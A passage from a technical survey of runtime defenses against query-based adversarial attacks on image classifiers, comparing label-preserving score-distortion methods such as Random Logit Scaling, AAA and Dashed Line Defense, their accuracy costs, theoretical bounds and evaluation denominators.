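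Chen and colleagues, who designed AAA, expect more of a defense. It should leave accuracy and the computation needed for training and inference unchanged, and it should improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. DENT, a defense that keeps adapting the model while it runs, does not meet the computation requirement. It preserved the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model, but they reported that it used more than 700% of the normal computation.

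By 2026, designers were treating zero accuracy loss as a constraint. Random Logit Scaling, by Dashtbani and colleagues, can't reorder the labels. Gradient Confusion Defense, by Javeri and colleagues, searches numerically for misleading probabilities. When the search occasionally puts a different label on top, the defense swaps the two labels' scores to restore the original prediction. This method is harder to add to an existing model, though, because it needs the derivatives of the logits with respect to the image, which someone who rents a model over the web can't compute. It also adds about 15% to inference time.

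### Extra errors against prevented attacks

Suppose a service receives 10,000 pictures, one of them adversarial, and a defense lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures by one percentage point. The defense causes about 100 extra errors and prevents at most one. If all errors are equally harmful, the operator is better off without the defense, even if it stops every attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise says that any drop in clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very rare and the errors they cause do little harm.

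Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this into a break-even condition. Let $p$ be the share of queries that are attacks, $A$ the accuracy of the ordinary model and $z$ the accuracy that the defense costs. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attacker costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the defended model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones. The two options then cost the same when

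$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z),$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} = \frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,(A-z)}.$$

(The simplified equation printed in the paper is missing a factor of $z$.) With $A = 0.95$, $z = 0.01$ and one attack per 10,000 queries, the ratio is about 106, so an error caused by an attacker must do at least 106 times as much harm as an ordinary one for the defense to be worth using. The table gives the ratio for other attack rates and for a drop of 8.5 points.

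| Share of queries that are attacks | Break-even cost ratio, 1-point drop | Break-even cost ratio, 8.5-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.05 | 9.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 106 | 983 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,600 | 98,300 |

A loss of 8.5 points in clean accuracy is realistic for adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. With architectures matched as closely as possible, the mean loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four combinations of dataset and perturbation budget, and was 8.5 points on ImageNet. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a two-point loss in exchange for protection but find a model with a ten-point loss unusable.

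Some evaluations use the attack rate in the first row of the table, though it may look absurd. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) tests defenses that learn from incoming queries, and half of the queries in its main experiments are adversarial. When the attacks stopped and the defenses were left as they were, clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points, which the paper attributes to the changed mix of queries. It treats the attack rate as a property of each environment and suggests retraining the defense when the rate changes.

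The 100-to-1 count also favors the defense because it treats an attack as a single query. Square Attack needs 74 queries on average to fool an undefended ResNet-50. If one query in 10,000 comes from such an attacker, the model receives about 740,000 queries for each adversarial picture the attacker completes, and a one-point drop in accuracy causes about 7,400 errors over those queries. However, an attacker who has found a picture that works can submit it repeatedly.

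### When one attack is very expensive

A drop in accuracy is easier to justify when a successful attack costs much more than an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues give the example of a system that approves loans. After an honest mistake, the borrower may return the money or a court may recover it, but an attacker may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. If an ordinary error costs $10 to fix and there is one attack per 10,000 queries, a one-point drop in accuracy is worth accepting once a successful attack costs more than about $1,060, as many fraudulent loans would.

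Raff and colleagues single out banks, governments and companies whose models are built into other companies' products as cases where robustness should be a primary concern. They also describe a fraud in China in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government face-recognition system and collected $77 million on false invoices. The case shows how large the losses can be, but it provides little evidence about small perturbations. Raff and colleagues would have used fingerprints or in-person registration with a cryptographic key rather than a more robust model.

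To use the formula, an operator needs an estimate of $p$. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of predictions, which gives a probable upper bound on the attack rate. When attacks are rare, the sample has to be large. To be 95% confident that fewer than one query in 10,000 is an attack, an auditor would have to examine about 30,000 queries and find no attacks.

A defense that never changes a label makes the estimate unnecessary, because with $z = 0$ the break-even ratio is zero at any attack rate. Even one prevented attack is then a gain. This is a good argument for label preservation, as long as the changed scores don't harm anyone and the attacker doesn't switch to an attack that doesn't use the scores.

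### All inputs or only clean ones

Preservation on all inputs means that the defended system returns the base model's label for every possible picture. Preservation on clean inputs requires this only for unmodified pictures, so the defended system may label altered ones differently from the base model.

If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the base model returns "dog", a defense can repair the error only by changing the label to "cat". A defense that preserves the base model's label on all inputs therefore can't repair any errors and can only make adversarial pictures harder to find.

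Keeping the label only on clean inputs would preserve honest users' answers while denying attackers theirs, but it is harder to achieve and verify than keeping the label on all inputs. The defense has to decide from the picture alone whether to change the label, and a clean picture near the decision boundary can look much like one that an attacker has pushed towards it. An evaluator can establish preservation on all inputs from the design, as with Random Logit Scaling, but has to test a sample to check preservation on clean inputs alone. If 1,000 clean pictures all keep their labels, the true rate of changed labels could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000. If only one query in 10,000 is an attack, that would mean about 30 changed clean labels for every attack.

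Adversarial training moves the decision boundary to make a model more robust, so it may change the predicted label even on clean inputs. The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison still classify 46.7% of images correctly on average under AutoAttack with a maximum-norm budget of 4/255.

Input purification tries to undo the perturbation before the classifier sees the picture. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PuriDefense*, write the training loss of a purifier $m$ as

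$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - m(x')\| + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - m(x)\|,$$

where $x$ is a clean picture and $x'$ an adversarial version of it. The first term rewards the purifier for restoring altered pictures, the second for leaving clean ones alone. They note that developers often set $\lambda$ to zero, in which case the purifier gets no direct reward for leaving clean pictures unchanged.

A defense that is allowed to change the predicted label may still fail to correct it. When Guo and colleagues put a single fixed purifier in front of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy under strong query attacks was only 5.1%. Their own method randomly chooses among several purifiers for each patch of the image, which makes the system's responses harder for an attacker to follow. Larger purifiers can also take more computation than the classifier, which is very expensive for a company that handles millions of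 images a day.

### Objections to the rule

A defense that keeps the predicted label also keeps the model's mistakes. The WideResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues tested is 77.1% accurate on clean ImageNet images, and AAA leaves essentially all of its errors in place. They argue that inputs the model already gets wrong are outside the scope of a defense, and that training can address those mistakes before a runtime defense is added. They tried this on CIFAR-10 by adding AAA to an adversarially trained model, which raised accuracy under Square Attack from 67.4% to 80.1% and left clean accuracy at 87.0%.

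The reply is reasonable for an operator who can retrain the model. But the retrained model has a clean accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary model, and avoiding that loss was the main reason for preserving labels. An operator who chose a runtime defense because retraining was impossible still has the base model's errors.

A more practical objection is that the rule protects the label but lets the defense distort the scores. Chen and colleagues themselves say that users need those scores to judge when the model is likely to be wrong. Dashtbani and colleagues mention that medical users need them to know which predictions are confident enough to act on, and that systems for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning pictures unlike the training data, look for a small gap between the top two scores.

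A clinic's software might send a scan to a doctor whenever the top probability is below 0.9. A scan with the same logits as the invented cat picture, 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, has a top probability of 0.80, so a doctor should see it. In one setting, Random Logit Scaling multiplies the logits by a random factor between 0.5 and 10. Any factor above about 1.5 lifts the top probability past 0.9, so the software would not send the scan to a doctor on about 89% of queries. The label would be the same every time, so a table of clean accuracy would show no loss.

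Designers respond in several ways to the concern that these defenses distort confidence scores. Dashtbani and colleagues recommend their defense mainly where the top label matters most, and say that applications that rely on confidence may need extra calibration or a more careful choice of factors. Fu and colleagues recommend larger score changes only where exact scores matter less. Javeri and colleagues cap the total change to the probabilities, although their defense still distorts them more on average than the four others they measured. Chen and colleagues go furthest and calibrate the scores as part of the defense. Calibration helps users who need confidence to be right on average, but a defense can be well calibrated over thousands of pictures and still report the wrong one of two pictures as more certain. AAA misleads attackers in this way.

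These arguments don't fully resolve the problem in the clinic example. A defense that changes the scores harms users who need them to be accurate. If users don't need accurate scores, the service could return only the label, and any score-changing defense should have to work better than that.

The remaining objection is that some papers' wording, next to a column of zeros for lost accuracy, suggests robustness without any drawback. Dashtbani and colleagues write that their defense "eliminates the trade-off between robustness and performance", and Javeri and colleagues call theirs "particularly suitable for deployment in security-critical applications". But these defenses avoid the accuracy loss of adversarial training only because they leave the decision boundary unchanged.

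The accuracy column shows whether honest users get worse labels, and a drop of 0% is a good result for them. When a defense keeps every label by design, that figure confirms that the code works as intended. It isn't evidence about security, because it would be the same for a defense that stopped no attacks.

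## How runtime defenses change the scores

Random Logit Scaling and Dashed Line Defense keep the base model's label on every input by construction, and Gradient Confusion Defense does so with a correction at the end. AAA finds its scores by approximate optimization, so it can occasionally change the label. Defenses that add random noise usually keep the label but don't guarantee it.

Margins below are in logits unless the text says otherwise.

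### Noise on the input

Random Noise Defense, by Qin and colleagues, answers a query $x$ with the model's output for a slightly different picture:

$$M(x + \nu v), \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

It draws a new $v$ for every query, and $\nu$ sets the size of the noise. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) proposed Small Noise Defense in the same year, which uses the same formula and takes one line of code.

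In an invented example, an ImageNet picture lies close to the decision boundary. Its top two labels, "tabby" and "tiger cat", have logits of 5.2 and 5.0 and probabilities of 0.25 and 0.20. If the margin near this picture is a linear function of the pixel values, with weights whose Euclidean norm is 10, the noise shifts the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of $10\nu$. If one draw at $\nu = 0.02$ shifts it by −0.3, the margin drops from 0.2 to −0.1 and the system returns "tiger cat". The label changes on 16% of queries at $\nu = 0.02$ and on 2.3% at $\nu = 0.01$, so a user who submits the picture twice may get two different labels. A picture with a margin of 1.5 and the same weights would practically never change its label.

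The noise also corrupts the comparison that guides a score-based attack. If the attacker tries a random Gaussian step of size $\mu$, the true margin changes by an amount with standard deviation $10\mu$. The attacker sees the difference between two noisy answers, and the two noise draws together add an error with standard deviation $10\sqrt{2}\,\nu$. For a linear margin, the chance that the attacker mistakes an improvement for a setback, or the reverse, is

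$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}{\mu}\right).$$

The attacker is wrong 30% of the time when the defender's noise is as large as the attacker's step, and 39% of the time when it is twice as large. Noise can at most reduce the attacker to guessing, so this rate never exceeds 50%.

Qin and colleagues also find that the ratio $\nu/\mu$ matters most. They prove an upper bound on the number of queries a gradient-estimating attack needs to converge, and the bound grows with $(\nu/\mu + \sqrt{2}/2)^2$. Compared with no noise, it is about 5.8 times as large at $\nu = \mu$ and 14.7 times as large at $\nu = 2\mu$. But an attacker may need far fewer queries than the upper bound, an objection Fu and colleagues also make. In one of Qin and colleagues' own experiments, the NES attack almost never failed when both $\nu$ and $\mu$ were 0.01. Qin and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model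 on noisy pictures so that it can tolerate larger noise, but that requires retraining.

Input noise can change the predicted label. These changes hurt honest users, but they also interfere with label-only attacks, which a label-preserving defense can't do. Label-only attacks spend most of their queries near the decision boundary, where a small shift is enough to change the label. In RayS, for example, one noisy label can make the attacker discard a useful change of direction. Byun and colleagues report that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut GeoDA's success rate on a CIFAR-10 model from 76.5% to 12.4% at 10,000 queries.

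### Noise inside the network and on the logits

Randomized Feature Defense adds the noise further in. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, run the network layer by layer and, at each layer $h_i$ they have chosen, replace the usual output with

$$z_i = h_i(z_{i-1}) + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

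The next layer receives $z_i$ as input. To first order, the margin shifts by the inner product of $\delta$ and the margin's gradient with respect to that layer's output. If this gradient's norm is 0.5 and $s = 0.4$, the shift's standard deviation is 0.2, and the tabby picture's predicted label again changes on 16% of queries.

The defense adds noise because the model's sensitivity changes during an attack. In the formula for the attacker's error rate, $\nu/\mu$ becomes $s/\mu$ times the ratio of the gradient norm with respect to the hidden features to the gradient norm with respect to the picture. Nguyen and colleagues found that this gradient ratio rose on a CIFAR-10 model after one step towards an adversarial example. The same noise therefore becomes more disruptive as the attack gets closer to success.

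The analysis assumes that the noisy model's average output equals the base model's output, and it counts an attack as successful if that average gives the wrong label. Under these two conditions, the two models have exactly the same adversarial examples, so the noise slows the search for them without adding tolerance.

The defense needs access to the network's layers, and its noise has to be tuned for each model. Dashtbani and colleagues searched for a good noise setting for each of their four classifiers and chose values from 0.35 for VGG-16 to 3.0 for ResNet-50.

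In *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Aithal and Li (2022) add noise to the logits only when the model's confidence is low. They reason that attacks often need pictures on the decision boundary, and they use low confidence to identify such pictures. Their ImageNet setting adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the logits when the top probability is below 0.3, so it applies to the tabby picture, whose top probability is 0.25. If the noise is −0.12 for "tabby" and +0.13 for "tiger cat", the logits become 5.08 and 5.13 and the label changes. Two independent draws shift the margin by a standard deviation of 0.14, so the label changes on about 8% of queries with this picture.

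However, low confidence is an imperfect sign of a small margin. A picture with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.47 for its top two labels is almost exactly on the boundary, but the defense doesn't act on it because its confidence is above the 0.3 threshold. The setting therefore works only if pictures near the boundary have many plausible labels. That may be common with a thousand classes, but with three, the top probability is always at least one third, so no picture can fall below the threshold.

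Readers of later comparisons should check which version of Boundary Defense the researchers ran. Javeri and colleagues describe theirs as adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to the logits, ten times Aithal and Li's ImageNet setting. Noise of that size would change the tabby picture's label on 44% of queries.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by one random positive number and draw a new one for each query:

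$$z' = m\,z, \qquad m \sim \mathcal{U}(a, b), \qquad 0 < a < b$$

The proof that the ranking survives is short. If $z_i > z_j$ and $m > 0$, then $m z_i > m z_j$. For the probabilities after softmax,

$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = e^{m(z_i - z_j)} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{m},$$

which is above 1 whenever $p_i > p_j$. This holds for every pair of labels, every picture and every draw, so the defense keeps the full ranking as well as the top label. It does require $m$ to be positive. When Dashtbani and colleagues tried a Gaussian distribution, which can produce negative numbers, they set a minimum of 0.2 for $m$.

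The invented cat picture from the first section has logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5 for "cat", "dog" and "truck". Here is what the defense returns for four values of $m$:

| $m$ | Returned logits | Returned probabilities | Margin in logits | Margin in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0, 1.25, 0.25 | 0.61, 0.29, 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 4.0, 2.5, 0.5 | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 8.0, 5.0, 1.0 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
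| 5 | 20.0, 12.5, 2.5 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 7.5 | 1.00 |

An attacker who remembers the lowest margin so far can get stuck after one small draw of $m$. In the earlier run of Square Attack, the striped picture had a true margin of 0.9. If $m$ happens to be 0.6, the attacker records 0.54. The square over the ear lowers the true margin to 0.4, but the reported margin falls below 0.54 only if the new $m$ is below 1.35. With $m$ between 0.5 and 10, the chance is 9%, so the attacker will probably discard a very good square.

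Multiplying the logits by a positive number can't hide a successful attack, because a negative margin stays negative. It also preserves the ratios between logit gaps, which an adaptive attacker may be able to use.

Dashtbani and colleagues also test a range from 0.5 to 1,000. With that range, the cat picture's top probability would be above 0.999999 on about 99% of queries. A service that returns probabilities would then return little more than the label.

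### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

Random scaling makes the reported margin unreliable, while AAA, by Chen and colleagues, makes it move in the opposite direction to the true margin over short ranges. The defense divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$, and inside each one it reports a higher margin when the true margin decreases. It uses intervals because reversing the trend over the whole range would distort the scores far more.

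Let $\ell$ be the true margin of the predicted label. The defense first finds the midpoint of the interval that contains $\ell$:

$$c = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{\ell}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The linear version then reflects $\ell$ about the midpoint, and the sine version adds a wave to it:

$$\ell_{\text{linear}} = c - \alpha(\ell - c), \qquad \ell_{\text{sine}} = \ell - \alpha\tau \sin\!\left(\pi\left(1 - \frac{2(\ell - c)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

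Chen and colleagues use $\tau = 6$ in both versions, with $\alpha = 1$ for the linear one and $\alpha = 0.7$ for the sine. A true margin of 8 lies between 6 and 12, where the midpoint is 9, so the linear version's target for the reported margin is 10. At a true margin of 7, the target is 11. When the true margin falls just below 6, it enters the next interval and the reported margin drops from about 12 to almost 0. An attacker who follows decreases in the reported margin therefore makes progress only by crossing a multiple of 6 in one step, and a longer interval makes such crossings rarer.

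The next table shows both versions on the first three pictures from the Square Attack run.

| Picture | True margin | Linear target | Sine target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Stripes and the square near the top left | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Stripes and the square over the ear | 0.4 | 5.6 | 2.1 |

Against the linear version, the attacker keeps the harmful square near the top left and rejects the useful one over the ear. The sine version's scores put all three pictures in their true order. With these settings, the sine version reverses the trend only in the middle of each interval. In the lowest interval, that covers true margins between about 1.7 and 4.3. Below 1.7, the reported margin falls along with the true one, so the defense gives little help to a picture that starts there. This is one drawback of the sine version, which Chen and colleagues designed for attackers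 who have learned to search uphill.

The defense then needs logits that produce the target margin. It looks for them by minimizing

$$\big|\ell(z) - \ell_{\text{target}}\big| + \beta\,\big|p_{\max}(z) - p_{\text{target}}\big|,$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the margin of the new logits $z$ and $p_{\max}(z)$ is their top probability. The second term calibrates the confidence. Its target, $p_{\text{target}}$, is the top probability after dividing the original logits by a constant called the temperature, which the defender tunes beforehand on labelled pictures. With a temperature of 2, the cat picture's logits would become 2.0, 1.25 and 0.25, and the target confidence would be 0.61. Chen and colleagues set $\beta = 5$ and take 100 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer, starting from the original logits.

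The two terms can conflict. The cat picture's true margin is 1.5, so its target under the linear version is 4.5. In a model with ten labels, a margin of 4.5 forces the top probability to be at least 0.91, whatever the calibration target is. A picture whose top two labels nearly tie has a true margin near 0 and a target near 6, which requires a top probability of at least 0.98. With a thousand labels, the same margin allows a lower top probability, because many labels can share the rest. In a CIFAR-10 example that Chen and colleagues plot, calibration pulls the reported margin below the ideal curve.

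Both default values of $\alpha$ are close to the limit for preserving the label. Above 1 in the linear version, or about 0.73 in the sine version, some target margins would be negative. At $\alpha = 1$, the linear target can be arbitrarily close to zero. For example, a true margin of 5.99 gives a target of 0.01. A small optimizer error could then change the label, even though the base model was confident. The method therefore almost always preserves the label but doesn't guarantee it.

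### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues start from a weakness they see in AAA: wherever its curve runs smoothly up or down, an attacker who finds the right direction can follow it. Their Dashed Line Defense breaks the curve into short pieces that alternate between two branches. Let $b$ be the largest multiple of $\tau$ that does not exceed the true margin $\ell$, and let $q = \ell - b$ be the remainder. The branches are

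$$\ell_{\text{upper}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)\,q, \qquad \ell_{\text{lower}} = b + h\tau - h\,q.$$

With $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, the upper branch is $b + 1.8 + 0.7q$ and the lower branch is $b + 1.8 - 0.3q$. For a true margin of 8, $b$ is 6 and $q$ is 2, so the defense returns 9.2 on the upper branch or 7.2 on the lower.

The fraction $q/\tau$ determines which branch applies. In the main experiments, the upper branch covers fractions from 0 to 0.02, from 0.04 to 0.06 and so on up to 0.98, and the lower branch covers the gaps. The branch therefore changes every 0.12 logits. A true margin of 8 has a fraction of 0.333 and falls on the upper branch, so this version outputs 9.2. At 7.9, the fraction is 0.317 and the lower branch applies, so the output is 7.23. At 7.75, the upper branch applies again and the output is about 9.03.

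The defense produces the reported margin by changing only the top logit. The cat picture's margin of 1.5 falls on the upper branch and becomes 2.85, so the defense returns logits of 5.35, 2.5 and 0.5. Both branches stay above zero as long as $h$ is positive, so the defense keeps the top label for every input.

As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls on the upper branch and rises on the lower branch. Within one interval, no reported margin on the lower branch exceeds any on the upper. Suppose an attacker searching for lower reported margins holds a picture with a true margin of 8 and a reported margin of 9.2. A proposed picture with a true margin of 7.9 has a reported margin of 7.23, so the attacker keeps it. Every picture with a lower true margin that is still at least 6 has a reported margin above 7.23, so the attacker rejects it. The attacker now accepts only pictures on the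 lower branch with higher true margins, which lead back towards 12, or a jump to a true margin below 6. Each step towards 12 makes the necessary jump longer.

An attacker who searches for higher reported margins has the same problem in reverse. If the attacker starts from 7.23 on the lower branch and tries a point on the upper branch with a true margin of 7.75, the reported margin is 9.03, so the attacker keeps the point. On the upper branch, however, a higher reported margin means a higher true margin, so the attacker now moves away from the decision boundary.

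With the defense, the scores for the three pictures in the table above are 1.53 for the stripes, 1.47 for the square near the top left and 1.68 for the square over the ear. An attacker looking for lower scores again keeps the square near the top left, which hurts the attack, and rejects the square over the ear, which would help it.

### The Dashed Line success bound

The bound in the second section, $p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}$, applies to a version of the defense that picks the upper branch at random with probability $p$ on each query. Fu and colleagues use it only for the proof, because repeated queries would reveal both branches. They argue that the result carries over to the fixed version, in which half of the strips belong to the upper branch. On the ImageNet validation pictures, 49.93% of the margins did fall there. The theorem makes these assumptions:

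- Within the perturbation budget, no class score changes by $\epsilon/2$ or more between two pictures at most a distance $r$ apart.
- Each proposal lies within $r$ of the picture the attacker currently holds.
- The clean picture has a margin of at least $\tau$.

The first two together mean that one step changes the true margin by less than $\epsilon$. To succeed, the attacker has to cross the lowest interval, from $\tau$ down to 0, and so must accept at least $\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor$ pictures whose true margins lie between $\epsilon$ and $\tau$. All of them have to land on the upper branch. If one lands on the lower branch, the attack ends, because every better picture then looks worse and zero is more than one step away. Multiplying the probabilities gives the bound.

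The result is sensitive to $\epsilon$. With $\tau = 6$ and $p = 0.5$, the bound is 3% if a step can change the margin by up to 1, 25% if it can change it by up to 2, and 50% if it can change it by up to 3. Above 3, the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative.

This makes the theorem hard to apply to Square Attack, the only attack in Fu and colleagues' experiments. The attack's opening stripes change pixel values by the full perturbation budget, and its later squares can change them by twice that. In the maximum norm, $r$ must therefore be at least as large as the budget, which puts every allowed picture within $r$ of the clean one. The first assumption then rules out any allowed picture with a margin $\epsilon$ or more below the clean margin. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\tau$, the attack has no adversarial example to find, with or without the defense. If $\epsilon$ is larger, the bound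 is useless. The theorem can be informative about attacks that take steps much smaller than the budget, but evidence that the defense works against Square Attack has to come from experiments.

A second theorem covers attackers who switch between downhill and uphill search whenever they stop making progress. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of switches is at least $2\lfloor(\tau-2\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor\,p(1-p)$. For $\tau = 6$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, this lower bound is two switches, which would do little to stop an attacker.

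### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and Dashed Line Defense look only at the margin. Gradient Confusion Defense, by Javeri and colleagues, also takes into account how the scores respond to the picture. Let $f$ be the margin in probabilities, the largest minus the second largest, and let $\tilde f$ be the same quantity computed from the returned probabilities $\tilde y$. The defense tries to make the gradients of $f$ and $\tilde f$ point in different directions:

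$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \big\langle \nabla_x f,\ \nabla_x \tilde f \big\rangle \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \xi$$

Here $y$ stands for the original probabilities. The distortion budget $\xi$ limits the sum of the absolute changes to them, and Javeri and colleagues set it to 0.5. An exact solution is difficult because $\tilde f$ depends on the scores the defense has yet to choose, so they approximate it:

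1. Compute $J$, the derivatives of the logits with respect to the picture.
2. Compute $\nabla_z f$, the derivatives of the margin with respect to the logits. If $d$ is the margin in probabilities, these are $p_i(1-d)$ for the top label, $-p_j(1+d)$ for the runner-up and $-p_k d$ for any other label.
3. Set the target direction to $g^* = -J^\top J\,\nabla_z f$. Each entry shows how fast one logit would fall if the picture moved in the direction that raises the true margin.
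4. Search for probabilities $\tilde y$ within the distortion budget whose own derivatives, from the formulas in step 2, have the largest inner product with $g^*$.
5. Divide $\tilde y$ by its sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.
6. In the rare cases where a different label is now on top, swap its probability with that of the original top label.

For example, if step 5 gives 0.44 for "cat", 0.48 for "dog" and 0.08 for "truck", the swap returns 0.48 for "cat", 0.44 for "dog" and 0.08 for "truck". On ImageNet, Javeri and colleagues save time by searching over only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities, those for the labels with the ten highest and ten lowest entries in $g^*$.

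For the cat picture, step 2 gives derivatives of about 0.303, −0.288 and −0.015. If the three logits respond to the picture equally strongly and independently, $J^\top J$ is the identity matrix and the target $g^*$ is −0.303, 0.288 and 0.015. Returning the original probabilities gives an inner product of −0.175. Returning 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 changes the probabilities by 0.36 in total, which is within the budget, and raises the inner product to −0.015, so the search ranks this answer higher. In this example, the defense flattens the slope that the attacker sees but doesn't reverse it.

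It is hard to reverse the gradient's direction while keeping the label. The formulas in step 2 always give the top label a positive derivative and the runner-up a negative one, so the reported margin still appears to rise with the top logit. The direction can change only through the other labels and how the logits move together when the picture changes. This fits the measurements reported for ten ImageNet pictures, where the average angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the defended scores ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. These averages are all below 90°, so the implied gradient typically still points partly in the true direction.

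For an attacker who takes very small Gaussian steps, an angle of $\theta$ leads to a wrong decision with probability $\theta/180°$, which is 28% at 50°. Javeri and colleagues point out that the defense is deterministic, so averaging repeated answers to the same query doesn't remove the bias. They also prove a bound for gradient-estimating attacks, but it supports the defense less well because the argument works only if the inner product of the two gradients is negative, which means an angle above 90°. Like the bound for random noise, it also only raises an upper limit on the attacker's queries, which doesn't prove that the attacker needs more.

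The approximation also has a gap, because two functions can have similar values and opposite slopes, and AAA is built on that possibility. Javeri and colleagues assume that because the defended and original logits have similar values, they also respond to the picture in nearly the same way. They justify this shortcut by its experimental results.

The scores users receive can differ from the original scores by more than the distortion budget, because steps 5 and 6 come after the search. With $\xi = 0.5$, the average change on 1,000 ImageNet pictures was 0.58.

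### Access and running cost

An operator who rents the base model over the web can still use some of these defenses. The operator can add noise to a picture before sending it. If the service returns all the probabilities, their logarithms equal the logits minus the same constant for every label. Subtracting it changes neither the margins nor the probabilities after softmax, so the operator can apply Boundary Defense, Random Logit Scaling, AAA or Dashed Line Defense to the logarithms. Randomized Feature Defense and Gradient Confusion Defense require access to the model itself.

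The added running time is small, though not always negligible. Chen and colleagues measured 1.016 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image without AAA and 1.163 with it, an increase of about 14%. With 60 optimization steps instead of 100, the increase was about 8%. The extra time doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a slower model.

| Defense | What it alters | Random? | Does it keep the label? | Access needed | Running cost |
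|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Noise Defense, Small Noise Defense | The picture | Yes | Usually | Input | One random number per pixel value |
| Randomized Feature Defense | Outputs of hidden layers | Yes | Usually | The model's layers | One random number per altered feature |
| Boundary Defense | Logits, when confidence is low | Yes | Usually | Scores | At most one random number per label |
| Random Logit Scaling | All logits | Yes | Always, by construction | Scores | One random number and one multiplication per label |
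| AAA | Logits | No | Almost always, depending on the optimizer | Scores, plus labelled pictures for calibration | About 14% more time on a CIFAR-10 model |
| Dashed Line Defense | The top logit | No | Always, by construction | Scores | Negligible |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | Probabilities | No | Always, after a swap if necessary | Derivatives of the logits | About 15% more time |

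## Measuring clean accuracy and accuracy under attack

A runtime defense can cost honest users correct labels, accurate scores or both, and an attack's success rate reveals neither loss. An evaluation should therefore begin without an attack:

1. Choose the pictures, and decide whether to include those that the base model gets wrong.
2. Run the base model on every picture and store its labels and scores.
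3. Run the defended system on the same unmodified pictures, and compute clean accuracy and label agreement.
4. Compare the two sets of scores, using calibration error and score distance.
5. Attack the base model and the defended system with the same budgets, and store the outcome for each picture.
6. Report each rate with its denominator and sampling error. For a random defense, also state what counts as a success.

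### Two denominators

Chen and colleagues evaluate AAA on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, including those the base model gets wrong. Their undefended model classifies 94.78% correctly before any attack, so a defense that kept every label and stopped every attack would also score 94.78%. Fu and colleagues test only pictures that the base model classifies correctly, one from each ImageNet class, so their undefended models have 100% accuracy before any attack, whatever their accuracy on ImageNet as a whole.

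To convert between the two, multiply by the base model's clean accuracy:

$$A_{\text{all}} = A_{\text{clean}} \times A_{\text{correct}}$$

Here $A_{\text{correct}}$ is accuracy under attack on the initially correct pictures. If the base model is 77% accurate and $A_{\text{correct}}$ is 60.9%, accuracy under attack on all pictures is $0.77 \times 0.609 = 0.469$, or about 47%. The formula counts a picture that was wrong before the attack as wrong afterwards. The result is approximate for Fu and colleagues' sample, which gives hard and easy classes equal weight even though the model gets more pictures right in the easy ones.

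Without the conversion, it is easy to misread two papers side by side. Chen and colleagues report 62.51% for AAA on an ImageNet WideResNet-50 under Square Attack, which looks close to the 60.9% for Dashed Line Defense. But 62.51% of all pictures is 81.0% of the correct ones. (The perturbation budgets also differ, at 4/255 and 0.05.)

When a paper doesn't state its denominator, it can sometimes be inferred from the decimals. Dashtbani and colleagues and Javeri and colleagues both sample 1,000 pictures, so any share of the full sample in a single run would be a multiple of 0.1%. They report success rates such as 59.85% and 30.71%, so the denominator is probably the smaller number of pictures classified correctly before the attack. Chen and colleagues, whose ImageNet figures also come from 1,000 pictures, seem to have attacked correctly classified pictures and multiplied the share still classified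 correctly by clean accuracy. Their 62.51% for AAA is 81.0% of its clean accuracy of 77.17%, and their 9.25% for the undefended model is 12.0% of 77.11%.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that some papers count any change of label as a successful attack, even if the original label was wrong. An attack that corrects the model's mistake could then be counted as a success.

### Clean accuracy and label agreement

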